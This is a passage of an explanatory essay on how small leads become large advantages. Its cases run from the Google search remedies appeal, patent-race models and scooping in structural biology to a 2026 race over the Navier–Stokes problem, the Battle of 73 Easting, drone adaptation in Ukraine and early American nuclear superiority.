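If Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing data will help Bing very little, but a ban on Google's payments for defaults could help it a lot. They think Bing would probably outbid the other remaining engines for the defaults, which would produce the even split in the table and leave users worse off. The court-ordered supply of search results may help newcomers more than data would, since they could immediately offer Google-quality answers to some queries, but the model doesn't cover it. The economists'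 brief proposes a compromise, "Pay for Half", under which Google could buy default status on only a fraction of devices and rivals could compete for the rest.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban before weighing the harm to Google's partners.

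In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing and supply requirements during the appeal because they were still months from taking effect, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

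## Races to be first in science and invention: how exclusive the prize really is

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone at the US Patent Office. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat for a telephone, a notice that an inventor expected to apply for a patent soon. Bell received his patent three weeks later. A patent lets its owner forbid everyone else to sell the invention, whereas Google's rivals are free to offer another search engine.

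An exclusive prize should turn the smallest lead into the largest possible gap, and in theory it can do so before the race has properly begun.

### How a one-week lead can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), modelled two equally efficient firms that want the same patent and can see each other's progress. The patent is worth $V$ and research costs each firm $c$ a month. Firm $i$ discovers the invention at a monthly rate $\mu_i$, which rises with its experience. Its expected profit is

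$$\Pi_i = \int_{t_i}^{\infty} e^{-rt-\int_0^t(\mu_1+\mu_2)\,d\tau}\,(\mu_i V - c)\,dt$$

where $t_i$ is the date it starts and $r$ is the interest rate. The exponential is the chance that neither firm has succeeded yet, discounted for the wait. The bracket is what a month of research earns on average, which is negative while a firm is inexperienced and positive later.

Suppose the patent is worth $24 million and research costs each firm $1 million a month. A firm must prepare for ten months before it can make the discovery. After that, discovery depends on luck and takes another ten months on average if one firm is searching, or five if two are. Ignoring interest, a firm working alone expects to spend $20 million and make a profit of $4 million. If two firms both continue until one succeeds, each expects to spend $15 million for an even chance of the patent, and so to lose $3 million.

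If one firm starts a week before the other, a lead of about 1% of the time the project takes, the late firm never begins, although it would win about 49% of the time if both carried on. Three months in, a firm still has about $12 million to spend on seven months of preparation and five of searching. An even chance of the patent is also worth $12 million, so from then on the firm does better to continue even if its rival never quits. The early firm reaches this point a week sooner, when the late firm still expects a loss if both continue. The late firm knows that its rival won't quit, so it quits. A day earlier, the early firm can see that this is about to happen, so it won't quit then either, and the late firm should already have quit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the start.

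This depends on the patent being worth too little to support two competitors. If it were worth $40 million, each firm would expect a profit of about $5 million even if neither quit. The late firm would stay in, and the week's lead would make the early firm only slightly more likely to win.

### Lucky breaks and hidden progress

The late firm gives up because it can never overtake the early one in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a small lead does not make the late firm give up if it can still overtake, which they call leapfrogging.

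A firm that is behind can overtake by luck. Suppose the firms need a preliminary invention instead of a fixed ten months of preparation, and that this invention also comes at random, taking a firm working alone ten months on average. Whichever firm gets it first is so far ahead that the other does best to quit. The remaining race is worth $14 million to the firm left in it. At the outset, each firm therefore has a roughly even chance of $14 million in return for about five months of research, an expected profit of $2 million. The firm that starts a week late has good reason to compete, and if it gets the preliminary invention first, the early firm quits.

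Secrecy can have the same effect. In another version of the model, research advances in steps, and a firm can take one step at a time or two at more than twice the cost. Each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm one step behind may be able to draw level by taking two steps before the leader can react, so the leader can't count on it to quit and sometimes has to take two steps as well. A firm two steps behind gives up. A shorter delay reduces the lead that a rival can overcome, and with no delay any lead is decisive again. A more valuable patent makes both firms work harder and makes overtaking more likely.

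Real firms hide their progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, analysed races in which each firm's progress is secret and found that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more.

### What second place is worth in science

Scientists mostly race for credit, and economists have often assumed that whoever publishes first gets all of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested that assumption in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question because each protein has one correct structure, so two teams studying the same protein do nearly the same work.

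Journals require scientists to deposit a finished protein structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which separate teams had deposited structures of the same or very similar proteins before any of them could see a rival's. They counted the team whose structure was released first as the winner. After dropping races in which the releases were less than two weeks apart, they found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

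All the losing teams had finished their work before they learned that another team had beaten, or "scooped," them. Winning teams were slightly more likely to come from a top university, but their structures were only about as good as the losers', and adjusting for differences between the teams barely changed the results. The study therefore comes close to isolating the reward for being first from any reward for better work.

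In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited its structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared two months later in the much less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

That result was fairly typical. Scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published than winners, whose publication rate was 88%. They were also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and received 21% fewer citations. The loser therefore got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The winner's share was only about 1.26 times as large, even though only one team could be first.

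Journal editors were responsible for most of the difference. Where both papers reached ranked journals, the loser received about 16% fewer citations, but the gap was only 4% between papers in the same journal. Some scooped papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, but 90% of these were already under review when the rival structure came out. Papers released within about a month of each other received equal attention, while those eight months late lost half their citations. Some of the late teams may have been slow because their projects were weaker, so the delay may not explain all of that loss.

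A lab's reputation could matter more than publishing first. Well-known labs that scooped obscure ones received 65% of the citations, while obscure labs that scooped well-known ones received only 46%.

Citations to a single paper may understate how much a scooped scientist loses. In the five years after being scooped, scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. A modest loss in one race can apparently put a scientist at a disadvantage in later ones, so a small lead can also grow more slowly, by compounding.

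Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they thought would happen to a team whose rival published first.

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

A 59% loss would leave the second team with about 29% of the combined citations instead of 44%. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those most worried about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. But Hill and Stein found that their estimates were still too pessimistic compared with the real cases most like the one in the survey.

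Mistaken beliefs of this kind can affect who competes. Someone who expects nothing for second place may abandon a project that would have earned 44% of the credit. Some teams learned they had been scooped before they deposited a structure. Those that persisted took about 1.4 years longer than teams scooped later, and used the winner's answer to work on new questions. They added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and were more likely to use an existing structure as a template, which the winner's release made possible.

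### The race to break the equations of fluid flow

Hill and Stein suggest that a scooped paper may keep more of its value in an experimental field, where replication is useful, than in pure mathematics. A recent race in mathematics seemed to offer especially little to anyone who finished second. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

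Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, were working on this together in a personal capacity. They used a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force pushes the fluid towards blowup. On 15 August 2026, with a lot of help from AI, they obtained a proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, can blow up under a smooth force. They then began rewriting the proof so that people could read it.

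OpenAI gives its account of what happened next in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set teams of AI agents to work on all those still open. Agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and on 5 September they proved that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, so the proof settled the problem. OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge the next day. The pair posted their Euler result on the night of 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proofs on the 8th. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the pair's result "a remarkable achievement" and regretted that outside events had made them release it far earlier than planned.

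OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that the problem might already be solved, whereas the follower in the patent model drops out when it sees that it is behind. OpenAI had enough computing power to catch up within days, and Buckmaster and Alpöge couldn't see its progress until it had finished, much like the hidden sprint in the model with delayed information. OpenAI also didn't need to be first to get what it wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," and a second proof would still have shown what its model could do.

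### Who deserves the credit

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster thinks almost nobody else was using smooth forcing, so OpenAI's use of it was "a bright red flag". Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and says the company did not answer when asked whether it had trained the model on them. Buckmaster does not claim to know that it did, and has called for an independent investigation.

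OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. In its announcement, OpenAI said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

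They also dispute how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. Buckmaster says the company made two offers on 6 September. The pair could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, or Buckmaster alone could write a paper presenting that proof and crediting OpenAI's model with finding it. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck has called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, and it has publicly recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a force.

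Quanta Magazine reports that both teams also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, regards those two as the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called OpenAI's solution a milestone but stressed that it followed a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

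### What the winner left behind

Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working, and on 20 November they released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force on the fluid. The absence of a force makes this result stronger than OpenAI's. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations, also without a force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Euler proof as readable by humans, and it also has a version that a computer can check.

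What had looked like one prize had become at least four results, and each side announced two of them first.

| Equations | With a smooth outside force | Without a force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November |

OpenAI got the credit for settling the official problem, and the result was a dramatic demonstration of its unreleased model. The company says it doesn't intend to claim the prize money. According to Live Science, company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, fifteen times the value of the prize.

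Much of the intellectual work also remained. Mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that they weren't learning much from OpenAI's solution. People can still earn credit for explaining why the fluid blows up or for simplifying the proof. But by being overtaken, Buckmaster and Alpöge lost the weeks they had hoped to spend making their first Euler proof readable, and Buckmaster apologised for the state in which they published it.

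The greater harm may be that researchers share less. Tao warned that even a rumour of progress on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. Structural biologists, who can easily copy one another's results, are already this guarded. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of them said they rarely or never circulate their findings before a journal publishes them.

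## The Battle of 73 Easting, 1991: how direct combat multiplies an edge

Buckmaster and Alpöge lost the race to OpenAI but kept what they needed to keep working, and they had a stronger result within three months. An army that loses a battle may have no forces left to fight with. Each tank it loses during the battle also leaves one fewer to shoot back, so a small edge can grow within a single fight.

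### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this into equations during the First World War. Suppose two tank forces, A and B, are in range of each other. Each A tank destroys $\alpha$ enemy tanks a minute on average, and each B tank destroys $\beta$. The two forces then shrink at the rates

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays the same throughout the battle. If A starts with $A_0$ tanks, B starts with $B_0$, and A wins, the number of A tanks left at the end is

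$$A_{\text{end}} = \sqrt{A_0^2 - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}B_0^2}$$

If 110 tanks fight 100 with equal weapons, the larger side starts with a lead of 10%. When the smaller side is down to 50 tanks, the larger has 68, and when the smaller is down to 20, the larger has 50. When the smaller side has none left, the larger has $\sqrt{12{,}100 - 10{,}000}$, or about 46.

If two sides start with 100 tanks each and one side's tanks are 10% more effective, about 30 of the better tanks survive. An edge in numbers is worth more than an equal edge in quality because an extra tank adds a gun and gives the enemy another target to destroy. A force outnumbered two to one needs tanks four times as effective to draw.

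The law assumes that every tank can hit any enemy tank, that crews switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the old one, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or brings up reinforcements. If the battlefield is a narrow pass where only one tank from each side can fight at a time, equally capable tanks destroy each other one for one, and the larger side has 10 left instead of 46. So the edge grows this way only if the stronger side can concentrate its fire.

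The equations also treat average results as certain. If chance instead determines which side loses the next tank, and each side's risk is proportional to the number of enemy guns, a force of 110 beats a force of 100 about 88% of the time. A 1% lead wins only about 55% of the time with 101 tanks against 100, but about 89% of the time with 10,100 against 10,000, because luck tends to average out over thousands of losses.

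The side with 110 tanks wins but loses 64 of them. The prospect of such heavy losses might deter its leaders from fighting at all, and nuclear weapons can make the losses much greater.

### The battle

On 26 February 1991, American forces won a tank battle with almost no losses. A US-led coalition was driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing, and Iraq had placed some of its best units, from the Republican Guard, in the coalition's path to protect the Iraqi retreat. Three troops (companies of 20 to 30 vehicles) from the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were scouting ahead through a sandstorm. Near a map line called 73 Easting, they ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna division.

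One of the three troops, under Captain H.R. McMaster, had 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys, which are lighter armoured vehicles. It attacked at once and hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and the Americans probably hit a second vehicle of their own by mistake.

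Compounding under Lanchester's law can't explain this result alone. The Americans were outnumbered, with 68 armoured vehicles against 113 Iraqi ones. If all the Iraqi vehicles had fought at once, each American vehicle would have had to be about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one for 67 of the 68 to survive.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) tried to explain where such an advantage could have come from. The whole war had been nearly as one-sided as the battle. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, a death rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its famously easy victory in the Six-Day War of 1967. Most published forecasts of coalition deaths had been more than ten times too high.

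Biddle argued that the usual explanations of bombing, better tanks and superior skill were incomplete. Bombing destroyed less than 24% of the Republican Guard's tanks, and about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it in all. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks of a 1960s design, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army. Superior skill also gave the Israelis a large advantage in 1967, but they suffered far heavier losses.

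### How mistakes and technology combined

Biddle argued that American technology made Iraqi mistakes much more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. Two of these mistakes were especially important at 73 Easting.

The first was how the Iraqis prepared their positions. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Republican Guard piled loose sand around theirs. In the flat desert, the piles revealed each tank's position from thousands of metres away and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells pass through a sand pile, through the vehicle behind it and out the other side. The M1's thermal sights could pick out exposed vehicles through the sandstorm more than 1,600 metres further away than the Iraqis could see.

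The Iraqis' second mistake was failing to warn their main force. They had posted observers ahead of it, but the Americans apparently destroyed the observers' posts before any message was sent, and the local commander didn't treat the silence as a sign of attack. Weeks of bombing had made this worse by teaching Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles, which attracted aircraft, and to run for shelter when explosions began. Many seem to have mistaken the first American shells for another air raid. In one part of the battlefield, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

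This also helps explain the Marines' success with old tanks. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty, and a 30-year-old tank can destroy an empty vehicle as easily as a new tank can.

### Refighting it on a computer

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, worked with the Army and the Pentagon's research agency to reconstruct the battle minute by minute. They surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and recorded what each vehicle did. Analysts could then refight the battle in Janus, an Army combat simulation, and change one feature at a time.

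The base case had all the American advantages and both Iraqi errors. On average, the simulated Americans lost 2 vehicles and destroyed 86, which is close to what happened. Biddle compared the base case with seven variations.

| Iraqi errors | Change on the American side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning (base case) | None | 2 |
| Neither | None | Almost 50 |
| No warning | None | 5 |
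| Poor positions | None | About 2 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Badly formed advance | More than 25 |

Giving the Iraqis both a warning and good positions raises American losses from 2 to almost 50, more than 70% of the force, and cuts Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. A warning alone adds almost nothing to American losses and good positions alone add 3, so adding the two effects predicts losses of only about 5. Multiplying them also predicts about 5, because good positions alone make losses 2.5 times as large and a warning alone leaves them about the same.

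The effect of warning the Iraqis also varies widely. When their tanks are behind sand piles, a warning makes almost no difference if the Americans have thermal sights, but adds 23 vehicles to American losses if they don't. When the tanks are dug in, a warning adds about 45 vehicles to American losses even with the sights.

This is because either mistake was enough to lose the battle. If the Iraqi tanks were exposed, the Americans could destroy them from beyond the range at which even an alert crew could see to fire back. If the tanks were properly dug in but empty, the Americans could destroy them at close range before their crews returned. A crewed tank in a properly dug position would have been safe from both dangers, because it can wait entirely below ground while its commander looks out of the hatch. Thermal sights then have nothing to detect until the attackers come close enough for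 the commander to see them and bring the tank up to fire.

American skill was just as necessary. In the last variation, the Americans arrive in nine small groups, each three kilometres behind the one in front, as poorly trained units might after a long drive. They keep all their technology and the Iraqis still make both mistakes, but American losses rise more than tenfold. Lanchester's law helps explain why, because under it a force that arrives in nine equal groups, each destroyed before the next appears, has only a ninth of the fighting strength it would have if it arrived together.

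Biddle concluded that new weapons were amplifying the effect of a lead in skill. The same lead was producing more lopsided battles than before, while battles between equally skilled armies might change little.

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it no more skilfully. When weapons are deadly enough to make every mistake dangerous, the side that makes fewer mistakes may win overwhelmingly even without better technology. None of the simulated battles tested this.

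### How far to trust the simulation

A simulation can reproduce one battle for the wrong reasons, so the close match in the base case is only weak evidence that the other results are right. The results also depend heavily on some of Janus's settings. By default, it gives both sides American standards of skill. The simulated Iraqis therefore shot accurately and kept their tanks in working order, and when Biddle removed their two mistakes they became almost as good as the Americans. The result of almost 50 losses is an estimate of how a first-rate army might have done with Iraqi equipment. The real Republican Guard would have needed to correct much more than those two mistakes to do as well.

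The Army ran its own version, in which better Iraqi positions made much less difference. Its analysts assumed that Iraqi tanks would be dug in with their turrets always showing, whereas Biddle assumed that they could wait out of sight and drive up a ramp to fire. Biddle considers the Army's version a half-corrected mistake. His view is reasonable, since Western armies do build such ramps, but the most striking number in the table still depends on assuming that the Iraqi positions had them.

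The simulated Americans also follow the same routes in every run, however many vehicles they lose. McMaster said in a 1994 interview that the plan would have been the same in each case, but real commanders might have stopped and called for help after losing half their force. The highest loss figures are therefore probably too high.

For these reasons the numbers are poor forecasts for any other battle. But the simulation does show how two modest-looking mistakes can combine to turn a hard fight into a massacre, and it provides evidence that simply adding up the separate effects of each cause would not reproduce that result. The Army's training exercises in the Mojave Desert support this. In hundreds of mock battles there, American units with M1A1 tanks have nearly always lost to a highly skilled resident force that simulates an army with T-72s.

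### Whether the Iraqis fought

Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, had already proposed a simpler explanation, that most Iraqi soldiers never meant to fight. Many officers expected Saddam Hussein to pull out of Kuwait at the last moment. Large numbers of soldiers went home on leave before the war and never came back. The army had five months to build defences along the Saudi border, but it let trenches fill with sand and marked the safe paths through its own minefields with wire.

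If this is right, we can learn little about amplification from the war. A tank whose crew won't fire is no more dangerous than an empty one, so destroying a hundred of them doesn't show how much skill or technology mattered.

Mueller's account fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but the Tawakalna division is harder to explain this way. Biddle points out that the division had moved into the Americans' path only two days before the battle, so its vehicles must have had crews. American crews reported heavy small-arms fire hitting their vehicles. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves, and a battalion that could hear the fighting stayed in place until the Americans destroyed it too. Few Iraqis surrendered while their vehicles still worked.

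Biddle also compares the Gulf War with the 1967 war, when Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. By his estimate, at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back in 1991, and they destroyed only 15 coalition tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles. Low morale can explain why so few Iraqis fought, but not easily why those who did fight destroyed so little. Mueller, however, also blamed poor leadership and tactics, so his account is closer to Biddle's than it first appears.

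### Whether one advantage was enough

In 1997 the journal *International Security* published three replies to Biddle's article, and Biddle answered each. In Biddle's summary, the political scientist Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough by itself. At Burqan, lightly equipped Marines had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks had hit M1s at close range without piercing their armour, which suggested that technology was enough.

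Biddle replied that Burqan was a much easier task, because the Marines were mostly defending, and skilled defenders had often stopped clumsy attacks without loss in earlier wars. Attacking prepared positions, as the Americans did at 73 Easting, normally brings far heavier losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits, although they were stationary and firing at exposed targets from very close range. Even so, they destroyed four M1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. Skilled defenders try to set up such shots. In the Second World War, 70% of German hits on Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear.

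Press and Biddle were also explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the coalition won so easily, and either advantage might well have been enough for that. Biddle wanted to know why it lost so few people, far fewer than the winners of other easy victories. The distinction would have mattered a great deal to a coalition general planning the attack, but probably much less to Iraq, since losing an army while destroying 50 enemy vehicles isn't much better than losing one while destroying two.

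The other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, gave more credit to air power. They argued that bombing had left the Iraqi army blind and pinned down, so the units still able to fight made no difference to the outcome. Biddle answered that the army had still moved some 600 tanks into the path of the main American attack. Bombing also could not have caused the Iraqis' lack of skill, because they had fought just as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced almost no threat from the air.

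Thomas Keaney added that 73 Easting was unusual because the Iraqis had rarely massed their forces for a proper defence. But the battle involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles that Iraq had placed across the main American advance, and nearby battles against the rest were just as one-sided. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of about the same size without suffering any casualties.

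Biddle's arguments are stronger in most of these exchanges, though this section relies on his description of the critics' arguments. None of their replies explains why good technology helped American units so little against a skilled opponent in the Mojave. But Biddle never shows that the Iraqis were as skilled as other defeated armies. If they were much less skilled, their lack of skill alone could explain more of the result than he allows.

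### Ukraine and the race to adapt

The battle ended before the Iraqis could learn from it. A longer war gives the weaker side time to adapt, which violates another of Lanchester's assumptions, that the effectiveness of each side's weapons stays constant.

In the earlier example of two forces of 100 tanks, one of them 10% more effective, the better force wins with 30 tanks left if neither side improves its weapons during the battle. If the other force copies the leader's improvement after losing 20 tanks, when the leader has lost 18, the leader still wins, but with only about 18 tanks left. If the other force instead introduces a weapon 10% better than the leader's at that point, it wins with about 17 tanks left. A lead that would decide a short battle may therefore be worth very little if the enemy survives long enough to respond.

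The war that began with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has lasted long enough for both sides to respond to each other many times. Russian leaders expected that Ukraine could not defeat an invasion, or at least could not sustain a long defence, according to the US Army War College's *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War*. But Russia's assault on Kyiv failed, and its assault towards Odesa stopped well short of the city (Biddle 2022, *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*).

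Drones then became one of the war's most important weapons. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera. If only one side had been able to use or counter drones, growth on that scale might have produced a result like that of 73 Easting.

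Instead, each side kept finding ways to counter the other's weapons. Jamming could cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers connected the two with a long optical fibre that unwinds as the drone flies. Both armies now use these drones but have adapted them differently. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), a Ukrainian technician explains that Ukrainians put electronics in the hollow core of the fibre spool, while Russians fill it with explosives.

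Defences against drones are improving quickly too. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that defences may catch up with drones in many situations, and that drones may never again dominate as they did in 2022 and 2023. It also warns that much of the data on drones' success comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources.

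Analysts disagree about whether this is a revolution. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, saw evolutionary change of the kind armies have always had to make. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine is transforming how wars are fought. But he also describes the war's latest phase as marked more by intense technological competition than by territorial gains. Both could be right, because new weapons can greatly change how soldiers fight without giving either army much of an advantage, as long as each can answer the other's improvements in time.

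Time to adapt helps an army only if the army can make use of it. Iraq had five months to prepare for the attack in 1991, but its best troops still fought from behind piles of sand, which gave them little protection.

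## American nuclear superiority, 1945 to 1962: a large lead that was hard to use

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1962 it still had more than seven times as many as the Soviet Union. This lead in weapons did not give it enough power to make Soviet leaders obey its demands. They tightened their hold on eastern Europe, built their own bomb and made their country the second superpower.

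### The two stockpiles

The American figures in this table for 1945 to 1952 come from the Department of Energy (1993), and those for 1955 and 1960 come from Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*. The last American figure comes from the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet figures are estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition.

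| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 |

Between 1950 and 1962, the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from 60 to 8, while the difference grew from 294 warheads to more than 22,000. If power had been proportional to warheads, the United States would have had 88% of the two countries' combined power in 1962.

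### What the monopoly obtained

The bomb's one great success as a threat was against Japan. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, President Truman warned that more atomic bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered, which it did nine days after the bombing. But Japan was already losing the war, could not retaliate, and had just been attacked by the Soviet Union.

Political scientists call a threat of this kind compellence, because it aims to make an opponent change what it is doing, whereas deterrence aims to stop an opponent from doing something new. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for every case since 1945 in which a government had backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, and found only ten. By their count, the United States didn't make one against the Soviet Union until 1962, long after the monopoly had ended. Truman suggested in his memoirs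 that a threat to use the bomb had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich (2017) points out in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that Truman never made that threat.

The mere existence of the bomb didn't make Stalin much more accommodating either. The Soviet government refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and closed the roads and railways into West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, but the ones he sent weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept West Berlin supplied, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.

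The monopoly may have been more useful for deterrence. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the planes supplying Berlin or invade western Europe. But nobody knows whether Stalin would have done either if the United States hadn't had the bomb, so it is hard to say how much the monopoly achieved.

### Why the bomb was hard to use

At first the United States had very few bombs, and they were not ready to drop. Teams of specialists had to assemble each one by hand, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them.

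Even a much larger stockpile might not have won a war. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee doubted that the bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to slow a Soviet advance into western Europe.

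The Soviet army could have responded to the destruction of Moscow by occupying Paris. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while Western planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. Many of these divisions later turned out to be well below full strength, but American leaders had to base their decisions on the estimates they had.

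Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, he refused to hand custody of the bombs to the armed forces, telling his advisers that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. No country has used one in war since 1945. In a Nobel lecture quoted in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, the economist Thomas Schelling called this absence "the most spectacular event of the past half century".

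Finally, the monopoly was short. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so even without Fuchs the monopoly would probably have ended by about 1951. By 1953, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005), both countries had developed hydrogen bombs, which can be roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

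### When more warheads stop helping

Many scholars of the late Cold War held that nuclear weapons had made it impossible for one nuclear-armed state to defeat another, a view that *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) describes as the premise of the "theory of the nuclear revolution". If each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, having a larger arsenal adds little advantage.

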